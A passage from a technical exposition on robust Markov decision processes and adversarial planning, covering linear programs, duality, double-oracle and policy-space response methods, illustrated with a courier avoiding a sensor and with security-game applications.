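The constraints keep $z$ at or above every $f\cdot c_i$, so minimising $z$ makes it equal to the largest of them. For the courier, the program minimises $z$ subject to $f_N+f_S=1$, $6f_N+3f_S\le z$ and $2f_N+7f_S\le z$. Its solution is $f_N=f_S=1/2$ and $z=4.5$.

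The program comes from McMahan and colleagues, but the cost constraint in their paper, $z+f\cdot c_i\le 0$, has the wrong sign. With this sign the program has no minimum, because $z$ can decrease without limit and still satisfy the constraints. McMahan repeats the error in his thesis, although his inequality for general games, a few pages earlier, has the right sign.

The program has one variable for each state-action pair, plus $z$, and one constraint for each state and each cost vector, so a solver can find the optimum in polynomial time. The action probabilities follow from $f$ as in an ordinary MDP. The planner may not have to randomise much, because the simplex method returns a corner of the feasible region, where the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of constraints. Since $z$ is one of these variables and every visited state needs at least one action, the whole policy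 has at most $k-1$ additional actions. With two sensor positions, the planner therefore randomises in at most one state, regardless of the map's size.

### The adversary's linear program

Now suppose the adversary draws $c_i$ with probability $q_i$. Since $f\cdot c$ is linear in $c$, the planner's expected cost is the same as if the costs were certain to be the average $\sum_iq_ic_i$. For a fixed $q$ the planner therefore faces an ordinary MDP, and the linear program over values finds its optimal cost. The adversary wants the $q$ that makes this optimal cost as high as possible, so it includes $q$ among the variables:

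$$\text{maximise } v(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s)\le\sum_iq_i\,c_i(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\ \text{ for all } s,a,$$

with $v(\text{goal})=0$, $q\ge0$ and $\sum_iq_i=1$. This is the dual of the planner's program, so the two optimal values are equal, and a solver that finishes one program also reports the solution of the other. For the courier it maximises $v$ subject to $v\le6q_N+2q_S$ and $v\le3q_N+7q_S$, where $q_N$ and $q_S$ are the probabilities of watching north and south. The solution is $q_N=5/8$ and $v=4.5$.

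By duality, the adversary gives positive probability only to cost vectors that are worst for the planner's optimal $f$, and the planner takes only actions that are optimal against the adversary's average costs. McMahan and colleagues solve a game of laser tag in which a robot crosses a cluttered hall to one of three goals while the opponent puts a sensor in one of four places, facing one of eight directions. The robot's best plan is a distribution over several paths. The opponent uses four of the 32 possible sensor placements almost all the time, with probabilities 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11.

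On large maps a general-purpose solver becomes slow, and decomposition methods, which add policies and cost vectors only as they are needed, take over.

### Cost sets described by inequalities

A list is a poor description when the adversary can set many costs separately. If it can impose or waive a fixed toll on each of 50 roads, there are $2^{50}$ extreme cost vectors, although 100 inequalities describe the whole set. Suppose, then, that the adversary may choose any $c$ with $Ac\le b$, and that these inequalities define a bounded, non-empty set. For a fixed $f$, the adversary solves

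$$\max_c\ f\cdot c\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ac\le b.$$

The planner has to minimise this maximum over $f$, and a minimum of a maximum is not yet a linear program. But the adversary's problem is itself a linear program, so one can replace it with its dual, which has the same optimal value and is a minimisation:

$$\min_y\ b\cdot y\quad\text{subject to}\quad A^{\top}y=f,\ y\ge0.$$

The two minimisations now merge into one linear program:

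$$\text{minimise } b\cdot y\quad\text{subject to}\quad A^{\top}y=f,\ y\ge 0,\quad\text{flow conservation},\quad f\ge0.$$

The linear program has one extra variable for each inequality and doesn't require listing the corners. Any feasible pair $(f,y)$, even one that isn't optimal, proves that the policy's worst-case cost is at most $b\cdot y$. McMahan credits the technique to Koller and colleagues, who introduced it in 1994 for games with hidden information, such as poker.

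Suppose the adversary has an extra-cost budget $B$ that it can split freely over all state-action pairs, on top of nominal costs $c^0$. The dual of its problem then needs only one variable $y$, and the planner's program is

$$\text{minimise } f\cdot c^0+By\quad\text{subject to}\quad y\ge f(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s,a,\quad\text{flow conservation},\quad f\ge0.$$

At the optimum, $y$ is the largest visit frequency, because the adversary does best to spend its whole budget on the action the planner takes most often. With a budget of 4, the courier's worst-case cost is $(3-p)+4\max(p,1-p)$, which is the larger of $3+3p$ and $7-5p$. This is the same as with the sensor, so the best policy is still to flip a fair coin and the value is still 4.5. Being able to split the budget doesn't help the adversary, because a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the set, and the corners here are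 the two sensor positions and the option of spending nothing.

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, generalise this formula. Let the adversary move the cost vector by at most $\alpha$, measured in the norm $\|\cdot\|_r$. Converted from rewards to costs, their result is that a policy's worst-case cost equals

$$f\cdot c^0+\alpha\,\|f\|_{r'},\qquad \tfrac1r+\tfrac1{r'}=1.$$

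For $r=1$ the penalty is $\alpha$ times the largest frequency, as above. For $r=\infty$, where the adversary can raise every cost by $\alpha$, it is $\alpha$ times the sum of the frequencies. In a discounted problem that sum is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, so the adversary makes all policies worse by the same amount and the nominal optimum stays optimal. For $r=2$ the penalty is $\alpha$ times the Euclidean length of $f$, which is smaller the more evenly the planner spreads its visits. The program is then convex but no longer linear. With $\alpha=4$ in this norm, the courier should go north with probability about 0.59 and can guarantee about 5.28.

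For a general convex set $\mathcal C$ of cost vectors, one can also solve the adversary's problem, maximising $v(s_0)$ jointly over $v$ and $c\in\mathcal C$, with $c(s,a)$ in place of the average cost. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues (2020) write the finite-horizon problem this way in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*.

### An adversary with its own MDP

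The same step covers a moving opponent. McMahan considers a mobile sensor that plans in its own MDP with visit frequencies $g$. Each time the planner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the sensor takes action $b$ in state $t$, the pair contributes $G(s,a;t,b)$ to the planner's cost. If both MDPs keep track of time and $G$ is non-zero only when the sensor can see the planner at the same moment, the sum over all pairs is the expected cost of being seen. Neither side can react to the other during the run, for example because an analyst looks at the recordings only afterwards.

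For a fixed $f$, the sensor has an ordinary MDP in which action $b$ in state $t$ earns $\sum_{s,a}f(s,a)G(s,a;t,b)$. The dual of its problem is a linear program over its value function $w$. If $t_0$ is the sensor's start state and $P'$ are its transition probabilities, the planner solves

$$\text{minimise } f\cdot c^0+w(t_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w(t)\ge\sum_{s,a}f(s,a)\,G(s,a;t,b)+\sum_{t'}P'(t'|t,b)\,w(t')\ \text{ for all } t,b,$$

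together with flow conservation and $f\ge0$. The planner's frequencies and the opponent's values appear in one program, whose size grows with the sum of the two MDPs' sizes, apart from the entries of $G$. A table of deterministic policies would be exponential in both directions.

*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) applies the construction to a problem with no real opponent. A user's comparisons between pairs of state-action combinations replace the cost function, and the goal is a policy that the user likes, on average, at least as well as any other. The rival policy acts as the adversary. This formulation allows cyclic preferences, which no single cost function can represent. Such preferences can arise when someone prefers whichever option is better on two features out of three. For $|\mathcal S|$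 states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, the paper's linear program has only $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|+|\mathcal S|+1$ variables, while the obvious matrix game has $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|}$ rows. The method uses long-run average frequencies and assumes that, under each deterministic policy, the process ends up in the same set of recurring states wherever it starts.

### Why stationary policies suffice

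So far the planner has chosen among frequencies that satisfy flow conservation and turned them into a stationary policy. A policy that remembers the past cannot do better if the planner does not see the costs. The proof for the discounted problem takes four steps.

1. Take any policy, however it depends on history, and let $f$ be its visit frequencies. They satisfy flow conservation, because counting entries to and exits from a state does not depend on how the planner chooses actions.
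2. Let $\pi$ be the stationary policy recovered from $f$ in the usual way, and let $x(s)=\sum_af(s,a)$. Substituting $f(s,a)=x(s)\pi(a|s)$ into flow conservation gives
$$x(s')=\mathbf 1[s'=s_0]+\gamma\sum_sx(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)P(s'|s,a).$$
The state frequencies of $\pi$ itself satisfy the same equations.
3. These equations have only one solution. If there were two, the sum of the absolute differences between them would be at most $\gamma$ times itself, and so zero. Hence $\pi$ has exactly the frequencies $f$.
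4. The expected cost of either policy against any cost vector $c$ is $f\cdot c$. The two policies therefore cost the same against every choice the adversary can make, and have the same worst case.

The argument holds for any set of cost vectors, even one that is not convex or rectangular. If the set is closed and bounded, a best policy exists.

Step 3 requires finite frequencies in an undiscounted problem. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) gives a counterexample with one state and two actions. The policy picks either action with equal probability at the first step and takes the first action forever after. The expected number of times it takes the second action is 1/2, while for the first action it is infinite, and no stationary policy matches both numbers. This limitation doesn't matter in shortest-path problems where every action has a positive cost, because a policy with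 infinite frequencies has infinite cost and the planner would never choose it.

### Why the order of play does not matter

If the adversary must commit to a single cost vector before the planner chooses, the courier pays only 3 with the sensor on the north route and 2 with it on the south route. The adversary can thus guarantee 3, well short of 4.5. The gap disappears once the adversary can choose from a convex set $\mathcal C$, because a mixture of cost vectors is then a permitted cost vector too:

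$$\min_f\max_{c\in\mathcal C}f\cdot c=\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\min_ff\cdot c.$$

The left side is never smaller than the right, since moving second cannot hurt. To prove the reverse inequality when $\mathcal C$ is closed and bounded, we pick a small $\varepsilon>0$ and a finite list of vectors from $\mathcal C$ such that every member of $\mathcal C$ differs from some vector on the list by at most $\varepsilon$ in each entry. Let $V$ be the common value of the two linear programs for this list.

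The planner's solution costs at most $V$ against each vector on the list. It costs at most $V+\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ against any other member of $\mathcal C$, because discounted frequencies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The left side is therefore at most $V+\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The adversary's solution is an average of vectors on the list, so it belongs to $\mathcal C$ by convexity. No policy costs less than $V$ against it, so the right side is at least $V$. The two sides differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for every $\varepsilon>0$, so they are equal.

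Grand-Clément proves the result in one line from a general minimax theorem for bilinear functions. The function $f\cdot c$ is bilinear because it is linear in each of $f$ and $c$ when the other is fixed. Both proofs rely on the set of possible $f$ staying the same whatever the adversary does, which is not true when the adversary can change transitions.

Neither proof uses rectangularity, and assuming it anyway can lead to a slightly worse policy and a large overestimate of its worst-case cost. Suppose the courier passes five junctions in a row, each with a north road costing 2 and a south road costing 3, and the adversary can place a single sensor on any of the ten roads, adding 4 to that road's cost. Always going north has a worst-case cost of $10+4=14$, which is the best possible. A robust Bellman equation treats each junction separately, so it allows for a sensor at every junction. Its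 solution is to toss a coin at each one, with an estimated worst-case cost of $5\times4.5=22.5$. The true worst-case cost of this policy is 14.5, because the courier takes the road with the sensor only half the time.

Gadot and colleagues prove that the robust Bellman equation always solves this enlarged problem, in which the adversary's set is the smallest s-rectangular set containing the real one. They also compare policies computed for linked and rectangular sets on a small MDP, with rewards drawn from a correlated normal distribution that the planner did not know. In the worst 5% of 1,000 draws, the linked-set policy performed better and was less sensitive to the assumed size of the set.

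### Several judges scoring one policy

In the welding contest, the adversary's probabilities $q_i$ become weights on the three judges. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the planner's program and its dual for this setting, and notes that for fixed weights, value iteration on the weighted sum of the rewards gives the values in the dual. To find a fair policy, the planner therefore has to find the right weights, though the policy may also have to randomise between actions that are equally good under them.

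This reading assumes that each judge scores the policy by its average cost over many runs. Suppose two judges score the courier, one using the first column of costs in the table and the other using the second. If the courier tosses a coin to choose between north and south, its average cost is 4.5 under both judges. But if the judges score a single run and the higher cost counts, going north costs 6 and going south costs 7. The coin toss then has an average cost of 6.5, so always going north is better.

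### Mistakes in using the solution

The planner should take its policy from the frequencies $f$. If it has solved only the adversary's program, which returns values $v$, these frequencies are the dual variables, or shadow prices, of the constraints on $v$. McMahan and colleagues warn that a greedy policy for the optimal values, though optimal in an ordinary MDP, need not be optimal here. A greedy deterministic policy is a best reply to the adversary's mixture, but the adversary may have a better reply to that policy, so the pair is not in general an equilibrium. For example, when the adversary watches north with probability 5/8, both routes have an expected cost of 4.5, so always going north is a best reply. If the adversary finds out, it will keep the sensor on the north route, which raises the courier's cost to 6.

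A policy computed for one start state may also be wrong for another. Suppose some trips begin at a warehouse, from which an access road costing 1 leads to the depot, and the adversary may put its sensor on that road instead. Nothing changes for trips that begin at the depot. A courier starting from the warehouse cannot avoid the access road, so the adversary can always add 4 to the cost there. Randomising at the depot then gives no protection and only adds the cost of sometimes going south. Always going north has a worst-case cost of $1+2+4=7$, whereas a coin toss at the depot has a worst-case expected cost of 7.5.

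A courier who started at the warehouse should not solve the problem again on reaching the depot. The new solution would be a coin toss, which is right if the adversary places the sensor after the courier arrives, but the sensor is already in place. If the start state is drawn from a known distribution, the planner can replace $\mathbf 1[s'=s_0]$ in the flow equations with the probability of starting in $s'$ and find one policy that minimises the worst-case average cost. That policy may be poor from any particular start.

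The solution can also be too cautious if the planner sees its costs as it goes. Suppose the courier delivers two parcels in a day, returning to the depot at no cost, and the sensor stays in one place all day. A courier who never learns the costs can guarantee an expected total of $2\times4.5=9$. A courier who sees the cost of the first trip can work out where the sensor is and avoid it on the second trip, which then costs 3 if the sensor is on the north route and 2 if it is on the south route. If the first trip goes north with probability $p$, the expected total is $(3+3p)+3$ with the sensor on the north route and $(7-5p)+2$ with it on the south route. These are equal at $p=3/8$, which guarantees 7.125, so this courier goes south on the first trip more often than one who never learns the costs.

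If the adversary can instead split a budget of 4, it can add 2.5 to the north route and 1.5 to the south route, so that both cost 4.5 on every trip. Seeing the costs then does not help, and the best guarantee rises back to 9.

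## Solving games with too many policies or interventions to list

The planner's linear program has one constraint for each cost vector, and the number of cost vectors can grow quickly. An adversary who places one sensor among 100 sites has 100 options, but one who places two has $\binom{100}{2}=4{,}950$, and one who places ten has about 17 trillion. If each sensor added its own cost, a few hundred inequalities could describe all these options. McMahan and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a location costs the same whether one sensor or both observe it, so the planner has to treat each pair as a separate option. In their largest problems, a cost vector has almost a million entries. Storing 32 of these vectors takes about 236 megabytes, and storing all 4,950 would take more than 36 gigabytes.

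Most of these cost vectors may not matter, just as the opponent in the laser-tag game rarely used most of the sensor placements. Decomposition methods therefore start with a small game and add a strategy only when it is a best reply to the other player's current strategy. They find these replies with a best-response oracle, a procedure that returns one player's best reply to a fixed strategy of the other. The planner's oracle is an ordinary MDP solver applied to the average of the adversary's cost vectors.

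### Adding policies one at a time

The single-oracle method keeps the full list of cost vectors $c_1,\dots,c_k$ but limits the planner to a short list of policies, with visit frequencies $f_1,\dots,f_m$. It applies Benders decomposition, a 1962 technique that splits a large linear program into a small master program and a subproblem. The method starts with the planner's best reply to an arbitrary mixture of costs, then repeats two steps.

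1. Find the adversary's best mixture $q$ against the listed policies by solving the master program:
$$\text{maximise }\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\le\sum_iq_i\,(f_j\cdot c_i)\ \text{ for } j=1,\dots,m,\quad q\ge0,\quad\sum_iq_i=1.$$
2. Find the planner's best policy for the average cost $\sum_iq_ic_i$. If it is already on the list, stop. Otherwise add it.

Each $f_j\cdot c_i$ is a single number, so the size of the master program does not depend on the number of states or actions. The program's optimal value is an upper bound on the value of the full game, since a planner with fewer policies cannot do better. The cost of the policy found in step 2 is a lower bound, since no policy costs less against $q$. The master program's dual variables give the probability with which the planner should play each listed policy.

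McMahan explains the method with a graph of the planner's lowest possible cost as a function of $q$. Each policy's cost is a straight line, and the graph is the lowest of these lines at each $q$. If $q$ is the probability that the sensor is on the north route, going north costs the courier $2+4q$ and going south costs $7-4q$. With only the north route on the list, the master program's solution is $q=1$, which gives an upper bound of 6. The best reply to $q=1$ is to go south, which costs 3. Once the list includes both routes, the highest point of the graph is 4.5, at $q=5/8$. No route costs less than 4.5 there, so the method stops.

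The planner can even have infinitely many options. In *The Price of Covertness* (2026), a vehicle chooses a continuous route through uncertain currents while a defender allocates sensing. The defender needs only a finite number of extreme allocations, so the method lists them all. It generates routes one at a time, solving a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation to find each one. If these solutions are exact, the current mixture of routes is no further from optimal than the gap between the bounds.

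### Adding policies and cost vectors together

With two sensors and 100 sites, the planner would rather not list all the cost vectors either. The double-oracle method of McMahan and colleagues starts with one policy and one cost vector and adds more of each as it runs. Let $V(p,q)$ be the expected cost when the planner mixes policies according to $p$ and the adversary mixes cost vectors according to $q$. Each iteration has four steps.

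1. Solve the restricted game, in which both players may use only the strategies on their lists. This gives $p$ and $q$.
2. Find the planner's best reply $r$ to $q$ among all policies. Then $V(r,q)$ is a lower bound on the value of the full game.
3. Find the adversary's best reply $c$ to $p$ among all cost vectors. Then $V(p,c)$ is an upper bound, because it is the worst-case cost of $p$.
4. Stop if the bounds differ by at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. Otherwise add $r$ and $c$ to the lists.

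When the method stops, the worst-case cost of $p$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, even against cost vectors that never entered the list.

The method converges because a list grows whenever at least one reply is new, and there are finitely many strategies, so eventually neither reply is new. Then $r$ was already available in the restricted game, where $p$ is optimal against $q$, so $V(r,q)\ge V(p,q)$. But $r$ is a best reply in the full game, so $V(r,q)\le V(p,q)$ as well. The lower bound therefore equals $V(p,q)$, and the same argument shows that the upper bound does too. Every planner strategy costs at least $V(p,q)$ against $q$, and $p$ costs at most $V(p,q)$ against any adversary strategy, so no strategy has a lower worst-case cost than $p$.

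Suppose the courier's list starts with the north route and the adversary's with the sensor on the north route:

| Iteration | Courier's list | Sensor positions listed | Solution of the restricted game | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | North | Go north, cost 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | North, south | North | Go south, cost 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | North, south | North, south | Toss a coin, cost 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

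In the first iteration, the courier's best reply is to go south and the adversary's is to leave the sensor where it is. In the second, the courier always goes south and the adversary replies by moving the sensor there. The upper bound rises from 6 to 7 because always going south has a higher worst-case cost than always going north. Since the bounds can get worse, an implementation should keep the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound found so far.

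In this example both lists end up complete, so the method saves no work. Suppose we add a ring road that costs 8, where the adversary could also put the sensor. The full table now has three rows and three columns, but the method goes through the same three iterations, because the ring road is never a best reply for the courier and so watching it is never a best reply for the adversary.

The double oracle method can produce useful bounds before it finishes. *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016) applies the method to problems where each cost may lie anywhere in an interval and the planner wants to limit how much the chosen plan's cost exceeds that of the best choice in hindsight. It also proposes using lower bounds from the first few iterations.

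### Tests on robot paths and planning problems

McMahan and colleagues tested both methods on the laser-tag map, which they divided into square cells between 10 and 50 cm wide. The robot could move in 16 directions, and each move cost the distance travelled. Entering an observed cell added a cost that fell linearly from 20 next to the sensor to 10 at the limit of its range. Because the result of every move was certain, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm could serve as the planner's oracle. The adversary's oracle checked every sensor placement in turn. The tests ran on a computer with a 1 GHz Pentium III processor and 512 megabytes of memory, and the times are averages over five runs.

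| Problem | Grid | Sensor placements | Linear program | Double oracle | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| B | 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| C | 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| D | 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| E | 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| F | 269 × 226 | 16 | not tried | 39.8 s | 17 |
| G | 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 s | 15 |

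The double oracle was about 476 times as fast as the linear program on problem E, but part of the difference on C, D and E was because the commercial solver, CPLEX, ran short of memory. The speedups of about 30 on problem A and 12 on problem B are a fairer comparison, though they are still somewhat too high because the double-oracle times exclude the overhead of calling CPLEX from Java.

The double oracle also beat the single oracle on all seven problems, by the widest margin on problems with many cost vectors. Finding the robot's best paths took at least 90% of the running time, so a faster path planner would have helped more than a faster linear-programming solver.

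None of the tests had random outcomes or anything close to 4,950 placements. For pairs of sensors with little overlap, McMahan and colleagues suggest evaluating each sensor separately and using the results to bound the pair's cost. A pair cannot add more cost than its two sensors would add separately, so the adversary's oracle could rule out many pairs without checking them.

*Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* (Horčík, Torralba and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to classical planning, where a general-purpose program finds a sequence of actions that achieves a set of goals. Any program that finds the lowest-cost plan can serve as the planner's oracle. In one example, a ranger can make seven moves between sites in a park before returning to base, and a poacher sets one snare. The ranger's best strategy is to toss a coin to choose between two circuits that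 together cover every site. The poacher nearly always chooses one of the two most distant sites, and the ranger finds the snare half the time.

With the best of three search heuristics, the planner found at least one plan in 146 test problems. The double oracle found an equilibrium in 125 of them within 30 minutes, including 85 of 90 patrol problems but only 3 of 12 data-network problems. The average number of iterations ranged from 5 to 18 across the five types of problem, and the maximum was 60. Later iterations tended to be slower. As the adversary mixed more cost functions, action costs varied more, which can make a cheapest plan harder to find.

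### How many iterations the method can need

The convergence proof doesn't rule out adding every strategy to the lists, and in some games the algorithm adds nearly all of them. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, begin with a game in which one player chooses a string of $k$ binary digits and the other tries to guess it. Optimal play mixes all $2^k$ strings, so finding the exact solution takes exponentially many iterations. The algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium after a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so an approximate solution does not take exponentially many.

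The next game has a simple solution, but the method takes a long time to find it. Each player picks a number from 0 to $n-1$, and the higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. Both players should pick $n-1$. But if the highest number on either list is $m$, no best reply is higher than $m+1$, so the lists grow one number at a time. If the players choose their numbers digit by digit in binary, a game whose number of states is proportional to $k$ can represent $2^k$ numbers. The expected number of iterations from random starting strategies is then proportional to $2^k$, even for an approximate solution.

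Both players influence the transitions in that game, but in another of Zhang and Sandholm's examples, the adversary controls only the costs. The process starts in one of $k$ states at random, the planner chooses between two actions, and the process ends. In each state, the adversary chooses between two sets of costs. The linear program for cost sets described by inequalities solves this game easily, since the adversary's choices add only about one variable per state. The double oracle may need at least $2^{k-1}$ iterations to bring the players' possible gains below $2/k$, which is more than half a million for $k=20$.

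This result assumes the worst starting strategies and the worst choice whenever solutions or replies tie. Zhang and Sandholm note that the example no longer works if the method adds a reply only when it improves the player's result by a minimum amount. They leave open whether such a rule guarantees a polynomial number of iterations.

Part of the problem is how the method chooses the mixture to reply to. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study rules that choose this mixture using only the payoffs in the restricted game. For any such rule and any number $N$, they construct a game with $N$ strategies per player in which the method either fails to converge or has to add every strategy. Some of these games have an equilibrium that uses only $S$ strategies, and a different rule would find an equilibrium in at most $S+2$ iterations.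 But that rule needs payoffs from the full game, which are usually unavailable in large problems.

Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of iterations usually produce strong play, even in games with too many states to list. They also point to variants for tree-form games that converge in a number of iterations polynomial in the size of the tree.

Long runs also use a lot of memory, because every iteration adds strategies. In McMahan's experiments with a simplified form of poker, each strategy took up about 7 megabytes. His modified method kept 55 strategies per player and replaced the least-used ones with a weighted average. It came within 20 cents of the optimum in 130 minutes, compared with more than four and a half days for CPLEX.

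In the online version of the double oracle, each player gradually shifts probability towards strategies that would have done well so far, instead of solving the restricted game exactly. After $T$ rounds, the players' possible gains from changing strategy are of order $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$, where $k$ is now the length of the longer final list. Whenever a new strategy is added, the players return to equal probabilities and lose what they have learned.

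*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the start. In a game over costs, this takes one multiplication. If the adversary's average cost vector over $\tau$ rounds is $\bar c$, a new policy with visit frequencies $f$ would have cost $\tau f\cdot\bar c$ in total.

The bound improves to order $\sqrt{k/T}$ as long as new strategies don't get too large a share of play when they are added. But it covers only gains from strategies already on the lists and does not limit $k$, so it is consistent with the exponential examples.

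### When best replies are hard to find

The planner's oracle is fast because costs add up along a path. They no longer add up if the planner wants to minimise the probability that any sensor detects it. *Layered Graph Security Games* (2024) shows that finding a best reply is NP-hard in games where only the first interception counts. The paper uses mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and finds them practical when the opponent randomises over only a few strategies.

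The adversary's problem can be just as hard. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves that computing a best reply is NP-hard for both players in a game where an attacker chooses routes and a defender tries to detect the attack. The proof for the defender uses the maximum coverage problem, in which the goal is to cover as many items as possible with a limited number of sets. Placing ten sensors to watch a mixture of paths is a similar problem.

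*Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) uses the double oracle algorithm to route delivery vehicles past an adversary who tries to disrupt them. Solving the problem exactly is intractable in theory, but with specialised routing algorithms as oracles, the computations take seconds on realistic problems.

If an oracle is only approximate, the bounds have to be wider. Suppose the planner's reply costs at most $\delta_1$ more than the best one, and the adversary's reply falls short of the worst case by at most $\delta_2$. Then

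$$V(r,q)-\delta_1\ \le\ \text{value of the game}\ \le\ V(p,c)+\delta_2,$$

which helps only if $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are known. In the courier's second iteration, suppose the adversary's oracle overlooks the south route and returns the sensor on the north route instead. Both bounds then appear to be 3, and the method stops with the advice to always go south. The true worst-case cost of that policy is 7.

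### Learned replies

When the process is too large for exact planning, researchers often train a policy by trial and error and use it as the reply, an approach known as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes PSRO as a generalisation of the double oracle in which a player can compute a new policy exactly or train it by reinforcement learning. In the cyber-defence simulation of *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026), finding even one exact reply requires solving an intractable MDP. The paper trains a neural network to find replies and uses a second learned component to narrow the defender's actions.

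Training takes a lot of computation, so some researchers fix the number of iterations in advance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021), which plans ranger patrols when poachers' behaviour is uncertain, stops after 10 iterations. The adversary's oracle is harder to train than the rangers' because it has to find both the poaching behaviour that makes the rangers' strategy look worst and the patrol policy they should have used. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) also limits the number of iterations. Its adversary reweights the predictions of a generative model of poaching.

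If even one oracle is approximate, the solution is no longer guaranteed to be exact. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) approximates one player's reply and therefore claims only an approximate equilibrium.

Wang and colleagues tested how errors in the best replies affect their method by replacing each action with a random one 10% of the time. On Leduc poker and a small version of the card game Goofspiel, their reconstructed weights then did worse than starting again from equal probabilities. Reducing the influence of past rounds helped, but they chose the size of the reduction after seeing the results.

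Zhang and colleagues try to make better use of each training run. Their method trains several candidate replies and, for each one, estimates how much an unrestricted opponent could gain against the best mixture of the current list plus that candidate. It then adds the candidate for which this gain is smallest, along with the opponent's reply to that mixture. In 13-card Goofspiel, after about 154 million steps of simulated play, the estimated gain was 0.046, compared with 0.193 for standard PSRO and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. The opponent in this measurement is also a trained policy, so the true gains could be larger.

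## Computing a policy when the adversary chooses the transitions

An adversary who controls the transitions also changes the visit frequencies, so the planner does better to return to the Bellman equation and take the worst case over the adversary's choices at each step.

Suppose an attempt on either of the courier's routes can fail and return the courier to the depot, where the courier has to choose a route and incur its cost again. An attempt still costs 2 by the north route and 3 by the south route. In the nominal model each attempt fails with probability 0.1, and the adversary can raise this to 0.5 on the north route and 0.2 on the south route. Always going north costs $2/0.9=2.22$ on average in the nominal model and $2/0.5=4$ in the worst case. Always going south costs 3.33 on average in the nominal model and 3.75 in the worst case.

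A planner who trusts the nominal model therefore goes north, and one who plans for the worst case goes south. Going south adds 1.11 to the nominal cost and lowers the worst-case cost by only 0.25. If the south route keeps its nominal failure probability, going south is better only when the north route fails more than 40% of the time. The robust choice makes sense only if the planner thinks failure rates near the limit of 0.5 are a real possibility.

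### Why the total cost is not linear

For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $c^\pi$ be the vector of expected one-step costs and $P^\pi$ the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The expected total costs from all starting states are then

$$v=c^\pi+\gamma P^\pi c^\pi+\gamma^2(P^\pi)^2c^\pi+\cdots$$

The expected cost of a policy depends on every power of the transition matrix. A probability that the process uses twice is multiplied by itself, and probabilities at different states are multiplied together. Averaging two models therefore does not average their costs. The north route costs 2.22 at a failure probability of 0.1 and 4 at 0.5, an average of 3.11, but it costs 2.86 at the average probability, 0.3.

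Products of transition probabilities are hardest to handle when the adversary's choices at different states are linked. Suppose a diversion at one junction puts the courier on a side road, a diversion at the next returns it to the main road, and finishing on the side road costs 1. If both diversions happen with the same probability $p$, the expected cost is $p(1-p)$. The worst case is $p=1/2$, in the middle of the adversary's range, so checking only the extremes would miss it.

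If the adversary can set the two probabilities separately, it can work backwards. At the second junction it never diverts the courier, so being on the side road costs 1. It therefore always diverts the courier at the first junction. Each decision is a linear problem because the later costs are already known, and a rectangular uncertainty set allows the same approach in any MDP. Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, finding the worst case for even one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

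### The adversary's own MDP

Once the planner has fixed a stationary policy $\pi$, the adversary faces an MDP with the same states. Its actions in state $s$ are the members of $\mathcal P_s$, the permitted combinations of next-state distributions for the planner's actions there. Choosing $P_s$ earns the adversary the planner's expected cost, $\sum_a\pi(a|s)c(s,a)$, and leads to $s'$ with probability $\sum_a\pi(a|s)P(s'|s,a)$. The adversary maximises, so its Bellman equation is

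$$v^\pi(s)=\max_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v^\pi(s')\Big].$$

For example, if the courier always goes north, the equation is $v=\max_p(2+pv)$ with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.5, and its solution is $v=4$ at $p=0.5$.

The theory of ordinary MDPs now applies to the adversary, so the adversary has a best policy that is stationary and deterministic. This policy picks one member of $\mathcal P_s$ for each state. Because the set of models is rectangular, these members together form a permitted model, and this model is the worst from every starting state. The sets $\mathcal P_s$ need to be closed and bounded so that the maximum exists, but they needn't be convex, just as an ordinary planner can choose from a finite list of actions.

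There may be several worst models for a given start state, and they can differ at states that the process never reaches from it. The solution $v^\pi$ of the adversary's Bellman equation gives the highest possible cost at every state, including those the process never reaches.

### The robust Bellman equation

The planner chooses the action probabilities in each state to make this worst case as low as possible:

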